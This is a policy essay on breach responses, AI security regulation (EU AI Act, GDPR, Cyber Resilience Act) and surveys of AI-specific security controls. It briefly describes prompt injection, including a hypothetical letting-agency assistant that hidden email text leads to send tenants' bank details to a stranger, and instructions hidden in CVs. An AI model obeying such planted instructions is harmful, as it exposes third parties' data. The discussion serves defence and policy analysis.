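Dana Turjeman and Fred Feinberg studied a breach that should have provoked an extreme reaction. Hackers had stolen the records of everyone on Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, including card details and sexual preferences. Michigan News' *Data breaches* (2019) says the pair followed 43,000 paying male users in the United States. Because the breach affected every user, the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They instead compared men who had joined in a given period with similar men who had joined earlier, to account for how use of such a site normally changes over time.

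According to *When the Data Are Out*, the men searched and messaged less after the breach and deleted more of their photos. Their behavior showed hints of returning to normal by the third week. Michigan News describes the average fall in activity as "surprisingly modest". Men who kept their photos private reacted less than others, perhaps because they thought a private profile had protected them from the hackers.

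Other breaches had similarly brief effects. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* found that digital payments at an Indian food-delivery platform fell by 9% relative to cash after a breach, but the gap had closed three months later. In an early RAND survey on the subject, only 11% of Americans who had ever received a breach notice said they had stopped dealing with the company.

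Users' attitudes recover after a breach, as does their behaviour. Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026), in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, surveyed 380 Facebook users before and after Facebook let people check whether the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained their data. Victims lost more trust than other users and became less inclined to stay on Facebook, but the differences were small. Six months later, the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. Only 52 victims answered that last survey, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

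Which emotion customers feel after a breach may affect their behavior more than how strongly they feel it. The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* describes a survey of 208 American consumers in which frightened customers were more likely to stop using a breached site, while angry ones complained on social media and then came back.

### Indifference, or nowhere else to go?

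Low switching may reflect a lack of alternatives rather than indifference. A Facebook user who leaves loses touch with friends who stay, and a patient may live near only one hospital. If so, people should react more strongly where leaving is easier.

*The Market Effect of Healthcare Security* (Kwon, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) compared 761 American hospitals and found that breaches had no short-term effect on patients' choices. Over three years, though, repeated breaches led to significantly fewer visits and admissions. The effect was significantly larger where hospitals competed for patients, and there was no significant effect where competition was low. Patients evidently did care about breaches, at least after several, but they could act on that concern only if there was another hospital to go to.

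*Unraveling the Impact of Data Breaches* (Kwon and Johnson, 2025), a later study of 1,766 hospitals, found that breached hospitals had 2.1% fewer admissions. Some of that drop may not be the patients' decision, since a hospital whose computers are down may have to turn people away.

Schlackl and colleagues tested the same idea in an experiment with 653 people, who imagined belonging to a social network that had just suffered a breach. Some read that most of their friends used only that network, and others read that their friends were spread over several. The first group was much more willing to stay but also reported more inner conflict, which suggests they were not indifferent to the breach.

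But people who were free to leave had also become more willing to stay and felt less violated when the researchers asked again several days later. Schlackl and colleagues suggest that people notice they are still using a service and conclude that they can't have minded very much. Low switching is thus explained partly by a lack of alternatives and partly by fading concern. Because the study used an imaginary network, it can't show how much each contributes in real life.

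The evidence from retail is also mixed. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, studied a retailer whose customers could easily shop elsewhere. According to Schlackl and colleagues, customers whose data had leaked cut their spending by 32%, far more than the reactions on Facebook would suggest. The drop was short-lived, however.

The Indian customers who switched to cash kept using the app but stopped giving it their card details. Chatbot users can also limit their exposure without quitting, for example by removing names from a document or opting out of training, but only if they know these options exist.

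### Leaving a chatbot

Chatbot users are much less tied to one company than Facebook users are. Only 43 of the 906 people in Grosse and Ebert's survey said they used a single chatbot, so nearly all of them already had an alternative. Switching may have become harder since the survey for people whose assistant holds years of saved conversations or connects to their other software.

Two groups have much less choice. Employees generally use the assistant their employer has bought. People whose data someone else feeds into an AI system, such as the letting agency's tenants or Uber's drivers, have no account with that system to close.

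The main obstacle for ordinary users is seeing the harm. Suppose a leak exposes the chats of 1,000 users and the vendor notifies them all. If 11% leave, as in the RAND survey, the vendor loses 110 customers. Suppose instead that a prompt injection harms 1,000 users and the vendor doesn't detect it. If 2.7% work out what happened and 11% of those leave, the vendor loses about three. These rates come from very different studies, so the totals are only illustrative, but the gap would still be large if ten times as many people recognised the injection.

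Publicity can put pressure on a company even if few customers leave, and breached firms advertised more security jobs after heavy press coverage. But reporters need to hear about an attack from someone, and with prompt injection that has usually been a researcher rather than a victim.

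## What laws and regulators require

Laws can require a vendor to take security measures before anything goes wrong, require it to disclose a breach, and let a regulator punish it afterwards. To meet security requirements, a vendor has to change its product or the machines that run it, preferably before launch. To meet disclosure requirements, it needs staff who can work out within hours what happened and whom to tell. People often learn that a company has lost their data only because a law made the company tell them. A penalty requires nothing in advance, so it changes behaviour only if vendors expect a regulator to catch them and collect it.

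### Attacks on high-risk systems

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, requires vendors to make "high-risk" AI systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or judges whether someone should get a loan, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures against threats specific to AI: tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself.

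Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers inputs designed to make a model err, which include an instruction hidden in a CV, though it doesn't name prompt injection. A vendor that sells a CV-screening tool in the EU would have to guard against such instructions, for example by stripping out invisible text and testing the tool with hostile CVs. It would also have to describe its security measures in the technical documentation. It would not have to stop every attack, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of security.

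The letting agency's assistant would probably fall outside Article 15, even though it reads strangers' emails and can access tenants' bank details. The Act classifies systems mainly by what they are used for, but the danger from prompt injection depends on what a system can read and do.

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law entered into force on 27 July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly to give companies the technical standards they needed before the rules applied. That is reasonable, since it is hard to build to "appropriate" security without a standard.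 But the delay also gave vendors that had done nothing at least 16 more months, after others had already spent money preparing for August.

Parts of the amended Act took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists new prohibitions and a transparency deadline for older systems that generate synthetic content, neither of which concerns security.

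### The most capable models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, which 10,000 chips would complete in about 29 days if each did 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. The developer must test the model by attacking it, assess and reduce the largest risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 changes did not postpone them. Models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

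The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, partly specifies what "adequate" means. The code is voluntary. Developers can sign it and use it to show compliance with Article 55, or show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the security part of the code, a developer first specifies which attackers its defences should be able to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The developer then keeps a register of every device and location that holds the model's weights, encrypts the weights, restricts which people and programs can reach them, screens staff for insider threats, and has outside experts test the defences. Protection continues until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. A model is exempt if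 it is less capable than one anybody can already download.

A March 2025 draft of the code set the minimum at RAND's level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The final code lets each developer define its own goal. This makes it easier to choose a weak goal, although the developer has to explain its choice to the European Commission.

These rules mostly protect model weights, which developers already have strong but incomplete incentives to secure. They do much less for customers' chats, which depend on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The GDPR has required security "appropriate to the risk" since 2018, without mentioning AI. It covers failures such as leaving a database open to the internet, as DeepSeek did.

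### Voluntary standards

The UK's code of practice for AI security has 13 principles, which run from design to the disposal of old models and data. Developers who follow it assess threats specific to AI, keep track of their models and data, document their system prompts, and test for security before release. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code in 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, on it in early 2026.

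Both the code and the standard are voluntary. Unlike EN 304 223, the harmonised standards planned for the AI Act will give a vendor that meets one of them a legal presumption that it complies with the matching part of the Act. A voluntary standard can still become binding on a vendor if a customer writes it into a contract.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require secure design and security updates for most hardware and software products. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains that the Act covers a product and its "remote data processing", meaning processing on the maker's servers that the product needs. A coding agent that people install would normally count as a product, but a chatbot available only through a web page probably would not.

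| Rule on protection | Status | Who follows it | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR security duty | Binding | Companies that handle personal data covered by the law | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding once it applies | Vendors of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
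| General-purpose AI code of practice | Voluntary | Developers that sign | Published July 2025 |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Any organisation that adopts it | Published January 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Any organisation that adopts it | Published early 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product rules | Binding once they apply | Makers of hardware and software products | From 11 December 2027 |

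### Whom a vendor has to tell

Under the GDPR, the company responsible for personal data must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the company must tell them too. A vendor that handles data on a customer's behalf must report a breach to the customer "without undue delay", and the customer's 72 hours generally start when it receives that report. A slow vendor can therefore keep people uninformed for weeks without the customer missing its deadline. To notify the right customers, the vendor needs logs that show which customers' data an intruder reached.

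Every US state has its own breach notification law. The first, California's, took effect in 2003. Most of these laws apply to a name combined with details such as a social security number, a driving licence number, or a bank account number with the code needed to use it. Uber's stolen licence records met this definition, so the company filed notices with state attorneys general. A stolen chat about someone's divorce might contain nothing on a state's list, even if publishing it would hurt them. A vendor with customers across the country has to check where each affected person lives, which details were exposed, and what deadline applies. Some states set a deadline of 30 days, while others require notice "without unreasonable delay".

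The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before its product rules take effect, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They apply when attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in a product, or when a severe incident affects its security. Under the timetable on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. The manufacturer files once, through a shared platform, with a national incident-response team, and the report normally goes to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time.

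A manufacturer can't control when its reporting deadline starts to run. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer's complaint or a news report can trigger it, just as an internal discovery would. A vendor that used to take a week to read messages from the public now needs someone to check them at weekends.

Article 55 of the AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories of the code of practice promise a first report within five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

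### A flaw that nobody has to report

Suppose a researcher shows the vendor of the letting agency's assistant that hidden text in an email can make the assistant send tenants' bank details to a stranger. The researcher used a test account with invented tenants. The vendor finds no sign in its logs that anyone else has exploited the flaw, and fixes it six weeks later.

The GDPR requires no report, because the vendor knows of no breach of real personal data. The state laws don't apply either, since nobody is known to have obtained any of the data they list. The Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws that attackers have exploited, and TechTarget notes that this excludes flaws patched before exploitation. The assistant isn't a high-risk system, and no serious incident has occurred under Article 55. The agency may never learn that, for at least six weeks, an attacker could have stolen its files with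 a single email.

EchoLeak was a similar case. Microsoft knew of no affected customers, but it and the researchers disclosed the flaw anyway. Another vendor could lawfully have kept an identical flaw secret.

The table shows how the duties change with what the vendor knows, assuming that the assistant is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and that people in both the EU and the US are affected.

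| What the vendor knows | GDPR | US state laws | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher demonstrated the flaw on invented data | No report | No notice | No report |
| An attacker used it to distort a summary of a public report | No report | No notice | Report |
| An attacker took source code containing no personal data | No report | No notice | Report |
| An attacker took tenants' names, account numbers and access codes | Report to the customer, which usually reports to its regulator | Notice in most states | Report |

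The second row is less certain than it looks because a vendor may regard a manipulated answer as expected behaviour rather than a vulnerability, as the dispute over Copilot showed. That position would be hard to defend for an assistant that obeys an attacker, since the Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. But the duty is only three months old, so regulators have had little time to settle such disputes.

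"No sign of exploitation" may also mean that the logs recorded too little to show any. A vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days can't rule out an attack from two months ago. Duties that apply only once a vendor knows of a problem give it little incentive to look for one, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require manufacturers to search their older products for problems. The GDPR partly counters this, because regulators expect appropriate security to include the ability to detect a breach.

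It seems practical to require vendors to tell customers about any flaw that could have exposed their data once it is fixed, including how long they were vulnerable and how far back the vendor's logs go. The agency could then check its own records. Requiring a public report for every injection flaw would be impractical, and early publication would help attackers.

### What disclosure laws achieved

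American states adopted breach notification laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. In a 2011 paper, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did this using identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, had found no statistically significant effect.

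It is hard to tell from the fall in identity theft how much companies improved their security. Some may have bought better security to avoid sending embarrassing letters, but the fall could also come from people who received a letter and froze their credit before a thief could use it. The laws may also have made victims more likely to report identity theft, which would make the estimated fall too small.

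A modest effect is consistent with the evidence that most customers stay after a breach. The estimate may not apply well to AI services. Identity theft is a reasonable measure of harm from stolen social security numbers, but a leak of someone's chats about an illness can hurt them even if no one opens a credit card in their name. The laws also often don't require a notification letter after a prompt injection attack.

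### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, responded to the ChatGPT bug of 20 March 2023 with an emergency order ten days later that barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew the service there. On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to change. ChatGPT was back by the end of the month, with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

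The fine came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first generative-AI fine under the GDPR. OpenAI's failure to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante was one of five charges. The others concerned the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and an earlier information campaign.

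The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, ruling that the Garante had no authority to make it. When a company handles the data of people in several EU countries, the GDPR gives the leading role to the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when the breach occurred on 20 March 2023. It incorporated an Irish subsidiary four days later, and the Irish regulator formally recognised the subsidiary in February 2024.

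The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. This argument has some merit, because otherwise a company could change its regulator after committing a violation. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion from the EU's board of data-protection regulators, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless there is already a final decision. Other national regulators had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

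The court did not consider whether OpenAI should have reported the breach. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the charges to pass to the Irish regulator (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has "temporarily" removed its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), because of the judgment, according to a notice on the decision's page. The court also cancelled the bank-style guarantee OpenAI had posted during its appeal, so the company currently owes nothing under the decision.

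OpenAI changed the product within a month of the Garante's emergency order, while the fine took more than 19 months and was later overturned. The order's lasting changes concerned privacy, and it did little for security because OpenAI had fixed the bug before the Garante acted.

Fines are also uncommon. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) cites official figures showing that 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. In 2025 Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. For a company, a 1.3% chance of a €15 million fine would be an expected loss of €195,000, far too little to pay for much security. A large AI vendor is probably more likely than that to be fined, because most GDPR cases are small complaints and regulators watch famous companies more closely.

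Regulators' cases against AI companies do not always concern security. In July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported failings that included poor privacy information, a late risk assessment and weak protection of minors, but did not mention a data breach.

### What the Commission can do

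The AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which avoids the problem that defeated the Garante. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 changes expanded the office's enforcement role.

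For a developer with €10 billion in sales, the maximum fine is €300 million, or 20 times what Italy tried to collect. An order to withdraw a leading model could cost the developer more and would take effect faster than a fine, which the developer could contest for years. The Italian ban is a small precedent for such an order.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, though officially it is still assessing their replies to its questions. Any case over Article 55 would have to establish what "adequate" security means. That definition would matter to every developer covered by the article, including those that never signed the code.

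### Investment or paperwork?

Laws can influence companies before regulators enforce them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI in companies, a field that covers fairness, transparency, privacy, security and safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work low priority. Staff who wanted money and colleagues for it found legal compliance a powerful argument, particularly in companies with established legal departments. The prospect of a law also often led companies to create formal policies and specialist jobs.

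Surveys of staff concerns fit this account. Staff ranked privacy first in all four surveys that compared concerns, and privacy has had strong laws for longer than most other parts of responsible AI. People working in Europe were also consistently more aware of the subject than those elsewhere, and often cited EU rules as the reason.

But a company can't prepare for a law it hasn't heard of. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source software organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security products and benefits from alarm about the deadline, but it didn't run the survey. Postponing a deadline may also discourage early preparation. A security manager who won a budget by pointing to August 2026 has a harder case to make when the date moves to December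 2027, and an even harder one if colleagues expect another delay.

The main objection is that companies respond with what Deng and colleagues call "symbolic compliance". Companies set up committees and write documents that satisfy the regulator, while their products stay much the same. Deng and colleagues cite legal research that found this pattern in American companies' responses to anti-discrimination law, and later in privacy. Their own review describes a similar problem in finance, healthcare and recruitment, where companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or assigned people with the skills to do it.

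Both findings can be true of one company. Fear of the law gets a budget approved, and the money may then go to consultants who write policies. The evidence that compliance brings in funding is fairly good because it recurs across countries and industries, though it rests mainly on what staff told interviewers. There is much less evidence that the money makes AI systems more secure. Of the 161 studies, only two ran controlled experiments and most concerned older kinds of AI, with little on chatbots or agents. No study in this literature examined AI rules the way Hajizada and colleagues examined ransomware.

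The amount of paperwork a rule produces probably depends on what vendors have to show. Most vendors of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance with Article 15, and could write a respectable policy on prompt injection in an afternoon. Article 55 is more demanding because it requires developers to attack their own models and document the results. A regulator could go further and require the up-to-date attack results that a careful customer would ask for, which would make it difficult for a vendor to obscure a bad result by pointing to a committee.

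## How widely AI-specific controls are used

Most of what outsiders know about whether companies use AI-specific security controls comes from surveys. The results range from about 7% of British businesses to 64% of the leaders questioned by the World Economic Forum, largely because the researchers asked different people about different things.

### Surveys from before ChatGPT

The early surveys covered machine learning, the general technique of training software on examples, when most business systems classified items or predicted numbers rather than writing text. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews at 28 organisations. Twenty-five of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample is too small to give a rate for industry as a whole, but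 a result this lopsided suggests that the problem was common.

Two years later, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry. Organisations that had been exposed to threats, or expected to become targets, tended to have more defences. This is consistent with incidents driving security, but each person answered only once, so the survey can't show which came first. Organisations with more defences might also report more exposure because they have more ways of noticing attacks.

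### British businesses

The best estimate for a whole country comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, using a sample meant to represent the country. The questions about AI were new that year.

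In the survey, 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. The survey asked this 31% whether they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI, and 24% said yes. That is about 7% of all businesses (0.31 × 0.24 = 0.074), and the share of all charities is also about 7%. DSIT equates 43% of businesses with 612,000, which implies about 1.4 million businesses in total and roughly 105,000 with such practices.

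A further 38% of the businesses in the AI group planned to introduce security practices within 12 months. If they all did, the share with practices would reach 62% by the end of 2026, though such plans often slip. Another 31% had no plans to introduce any.

The 24% figure may understate the use of security practices, because it includes businesses still considering AI, which have nothing to secure yet. But even if every business with practices was already using AI, the practices would cover only 7.4 out of every 21 users, or 35%. At least 65% of the businesses using AI reported no security practices for it.

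The question was also broad, so both a one-line rule against pasting clients' names into a chatbot and a technical limit on what an assistant can do after reading a stranger's email would count as practices. But a business can have protection without having a practice. If the letting agency's vendor strips invisible text from emails, the agency benefits even though nobody there has thought about it. The 7% therefore better reflects the share of businesses that manage AI risks themselves than the share with any protection.

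Larger businesses are more likely to have adopted AI tools (39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones). DSIT's discussion of AI does not break down the security practices by business size. Large businesses probably have more of them, since 90% require two-factor authentication, compared with 43% of micro businesses, the smallest group. But they probably also connect AI to more of their systems, so they have more to protect.

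Almost half of all businesses (45%) told DSIT that AI was not relevant to them. Some of them probably have staff who use it. A roofing firm whose bookkeeper drafts letters in ChatGPT, for example, could easily have given that answer. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, a year earlier, roughly a quarter of UK adults used chatbots regularly and used them at work. The two surveys' figures are not directly comparable, because most British businesses are tiny and many adults work for large ones.

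One small business in DSIT's longer interviews ran only a website chatbot, which it described as "very restricted". This is a simple and effective AI-specific control, because restricting the records a chatbot can access limits what it can leak.

A charity had a weaker basis for its confidence, because it believed that using "closed-source" AI kept its data in-house. A model is closed-source if its developer has not published it, which does not determine where users' data goes. ChatGPT's main models are closed, and using them means sending text to OpenAI. An open-weight model can run on an organisation's own computer without sending text anywhere. The charity may have had a good contract with its vendor, but choosing a closed-source model did not in itself protect its data. It could still have truthfully told the survey that it had a practice for managing AI risk.

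Other organisations were waiting for official guidance. A large travel business wanted the government to establish a standard framework for AI, although the government had published its code of practice for AI security in January 2025, at least six months before the interview. The business may have wanted something broader or binding, or it may not have known about the code. Only 1% of businesses named the National Cyber Security Centre when DSIT asked where they got security advice.

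### Why ordinary controls spread more easily

The same survey shows how quickly customers can spread an ordinary security standard. The share of large businesses that required their suppliers to hold a security certificate or accreditation rose from 21% to 41% in a year. The share that specifically required Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate, rose from 10% to 26%. The share that held Cyber Essentials themselves also rose, from 21% to 35% among large businesses and from 5% to 12% among small ones. One small technology company was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". Only 155 large businesses took part, so the exact figures are uncertain, but DSIT found the increases statistically significant.

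Customers can easily ask for a certificate because a supplier either has it or does not. Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and software updates. Neither it nor the certificates that AI vendors hold measure resistance to prompt injection. A customer worried about prompt injection would have to request the results of test attacks and understand them. Few British businesses have staff who could do this, which may be one reason why AI-specific controls have spread slowly.

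Insurers add to the demand for ordinary security certificates. A charity told DSIT that cyber insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without at least Cyber Essentials. Another found the standard of little use but was considering the more demanding Cyber Essentials Plus because insurers had begun to favour it.

### IBM's reports on breached organisations

IBM publishes a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025 and was the first edition to ask about security for AI. The next edition covers 602 organisations breached in the following 12 months. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), Ponemon selected the organisations by judgement, not at random, and thinks the sample leans towards those with more mature security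 programmes. IBM also sells products that address the weaknesses it reports.

| What organisations reported | Share of whom | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach of an AI model or application | All in the sample | 13% | 21% |
| Lacked proper AI access controls | Those with such a breach | 97% | 92% |
| No finished policy for governing AI | All in the sample | 63% | 68% |
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 2025: those with a finished policy; 2026: unclear | 45% | 38% |
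| Regular audits for unapproved AI | As above | 34% | 29% |
| Test attacks on their AI | As above | 22% | 25% |

Two IBM publications from 2026 support the first two rows. *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* puts AI-related breaches at "more than 20%", and *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* gives the 92% figure. The exact figure of 21% appears in Emerging Europe's account and in a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson.

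If the two samples are comparable, the rise from 13% to 21% is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. More organisations were using AI systems, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the systems became less secure. In the 2025 study, another 8% did not know whether they had experienced such a breach, so better detection could also raise the count.

The fall from 97% to 92% in the share of organisations with an AI-related breach that lacked proper access controls means much less. About two of roughly 78 such organisations had these controls in 2025, and about ten of 126 had them in 2026. With counts this small and different samples, the change is not good evidence of improvement.

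These access controls are also mostly ordinary security applied to AI. They include multi-factor authentication and job-based permissions, according to Emerging Europe. They suit the most common causes of AI-related breaches in 2026, which IBM lists as compromised applications, APIs or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). In 2025, prompt injection featured in 17% of AI-related incidents, or about 13 organisations. Of the measures in the table, test attacks come closest to an AI-specific control, and their share rose slightly.

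The share of organisations without a finished policy rose from 63% to 68% in a year, but the share that had not started one fell. Emerging Europe reports that 35% had no policy and 33% were still writing one, compared with 41% and 22% the year before. The five-point rise in the total could just about have arisen by chance, even if both samples were random. An unfinished policy is also not always worse than a finished one that the organisation has stopped thinking about.

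Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) describes the change in strict approval for AI deployments from 45% to 38% as a marked decrease, but the two figures may not be comparable. IBM's 2025 figure of 45% covers only the 37% of organisations that had a finished policy, so about 100 of the 600 organisations in the sample, or 17%, had strict approval. Neither Security Management nor Emerging Europe makes clear whether the 38% also covers only organisations with a finished policy. If it does, strict approval fell from 17% of all organisations to about 12%. If it covers the whole sample, strict approval more than doubled, from 17% to 38%. The figures therefore don't show whether companies became more careful about deploying AI.

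Sources also differ on which organisations a figure covers. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) applies the 68% without policies to organisations that had an AI-related incident, while Emerging Europe applies it to the whole sample. IBM's 2025 report states that 87% of organisations had no policies or processes to mitigate AI risk, but also that about a third regularly audited their AI models. Because an audit is a process, both figures can't be true of the same group.

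### Do access controls prevent AI breaches?

About 126 of the 602 organisations (21%) had an AI-related breach, and about 116 of those (92%) lacked proper access controls. We can't conclude from the 92% alone that access controls would have prevented most of these breaches, without knowing what share of the organisations that had no AI-related breach also lacked them. If that share was also 92%, organisations with controls were breached just as often as those without.

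IBM supplies part of the comparison, reporting that 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data. That is about 241 organisations with controls and 361 without. If the ten with controls and an AI-related breach are among the 241, the rates are:

- with access controls, 10 of 241 had an AI-related breach, or 4%
- without them, 116 of 361 did, or 32%.

The nearly eightfold difference depends on treating two questions as one. The 92% concerns "proper" access controls, while the 40% concerns any access controls. An organisation with a weak password rule could count as having access controls but not proper ones. Managers who have just lost data through an AI system are also unlikely to describe its controls as proper.

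Another problem is that every organisation in the sample had a breach of some kind. Suppose that 1,000 companies have access controls and 1,000 don't, and that 10% of each group has an AI-related breach, so the controls achieve nothing. Companies with controls may be larger, and larger companies report more breaches in general. In DSIT's survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of micro businesses. So suppose also that, among companies that had no AI-related breach, 40% of those with controls report some other breach, compared with 10% of those without.

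A study of breached companies would then include 460 with controls, of which 100 (22%) had an AI-related breach, and 190 without controls, of which 100 (53%) had one. The controls would appear to cut the risk by more than half even though they had no effect.

Including companies that use no AI would instead make controls look less useful than they are, because these companies have no AI access controls and cannot have a breach of their AI. Access controls very likely help, since so many attackers log in with a stolen key. But this judgment is based on how the attacks work, and a company can't use IBM's figures to estimate how much the controls would reduce its risk.

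### Larger companies and outside scans

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports much more encouraging results. Of about 800 business and security leaders worldwide, 64% said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier.

This is compatible with the British figure of 7%. DSIT's estimate gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank, and small firms far outnumber banks. The Forum's respondents tend to come from large organisations with security departments. If most large companies assess AI tools and most small firms don't, most employees could work for a business that assesses them even though very few businesses do.

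The question is also a weak test, because a company could answer yes even if its process approves every tool. It would be more useful to know how many tools failed the assessment, or how many companies repeated it after a model upgrade.

Scanning companies from outside avoids relying on what they report about themselves. Black Kite, which sells security ratings of suppliers, has scanned 18,160 AI companies. Such a scan can detect an outdated server, a badly configured email domain or a staff password for sale online, but not whether an assistant needs approval before sending an email or who can copy the model's weights. Even a very large scan therefore provides evidence about AI companies' ordinary security, but little about their AI-specific controls. Black Kite also has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, because worried customers are more likely to buy its ratings.

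### Bans, nudges and approved tools

An employer's controls cover only the AI it knows about, so they can miss shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without approval. Emerging Europe reports that 43% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% the year before.

Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, examined what employers do about shadow AI (staff use of unapproved AI tools). Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 senior staff from 27 Australian organisations that provide communications, energy, or water and sewerage services. Participants at 26 of the organisations described shadow AI as common, and one estimated that 80 or 90% of people used it. The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular.

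The organisation that blocked everything may have eliminated shadow AI, which would support a ban, or it may only have lost sight of it. Its managers would struggle to tell which. Participants elsewhere argued that bans push people onto their own phones, where the employer can't see what they do, and one pointed out that staff can always photograph a screen.

Most organisations preferred to monitor use with software that detects uploads to public AI services, and one recorded more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Some then spoke to the staff involved, for example to explain that the approved assistant could run the model they liked. Others tried nudges, such as a screen warning people not to share sensitive data. A few switched off risky features, including agents, but kept the rest of the tool available. Of these measures, switching off agents protects most against prompt injection.

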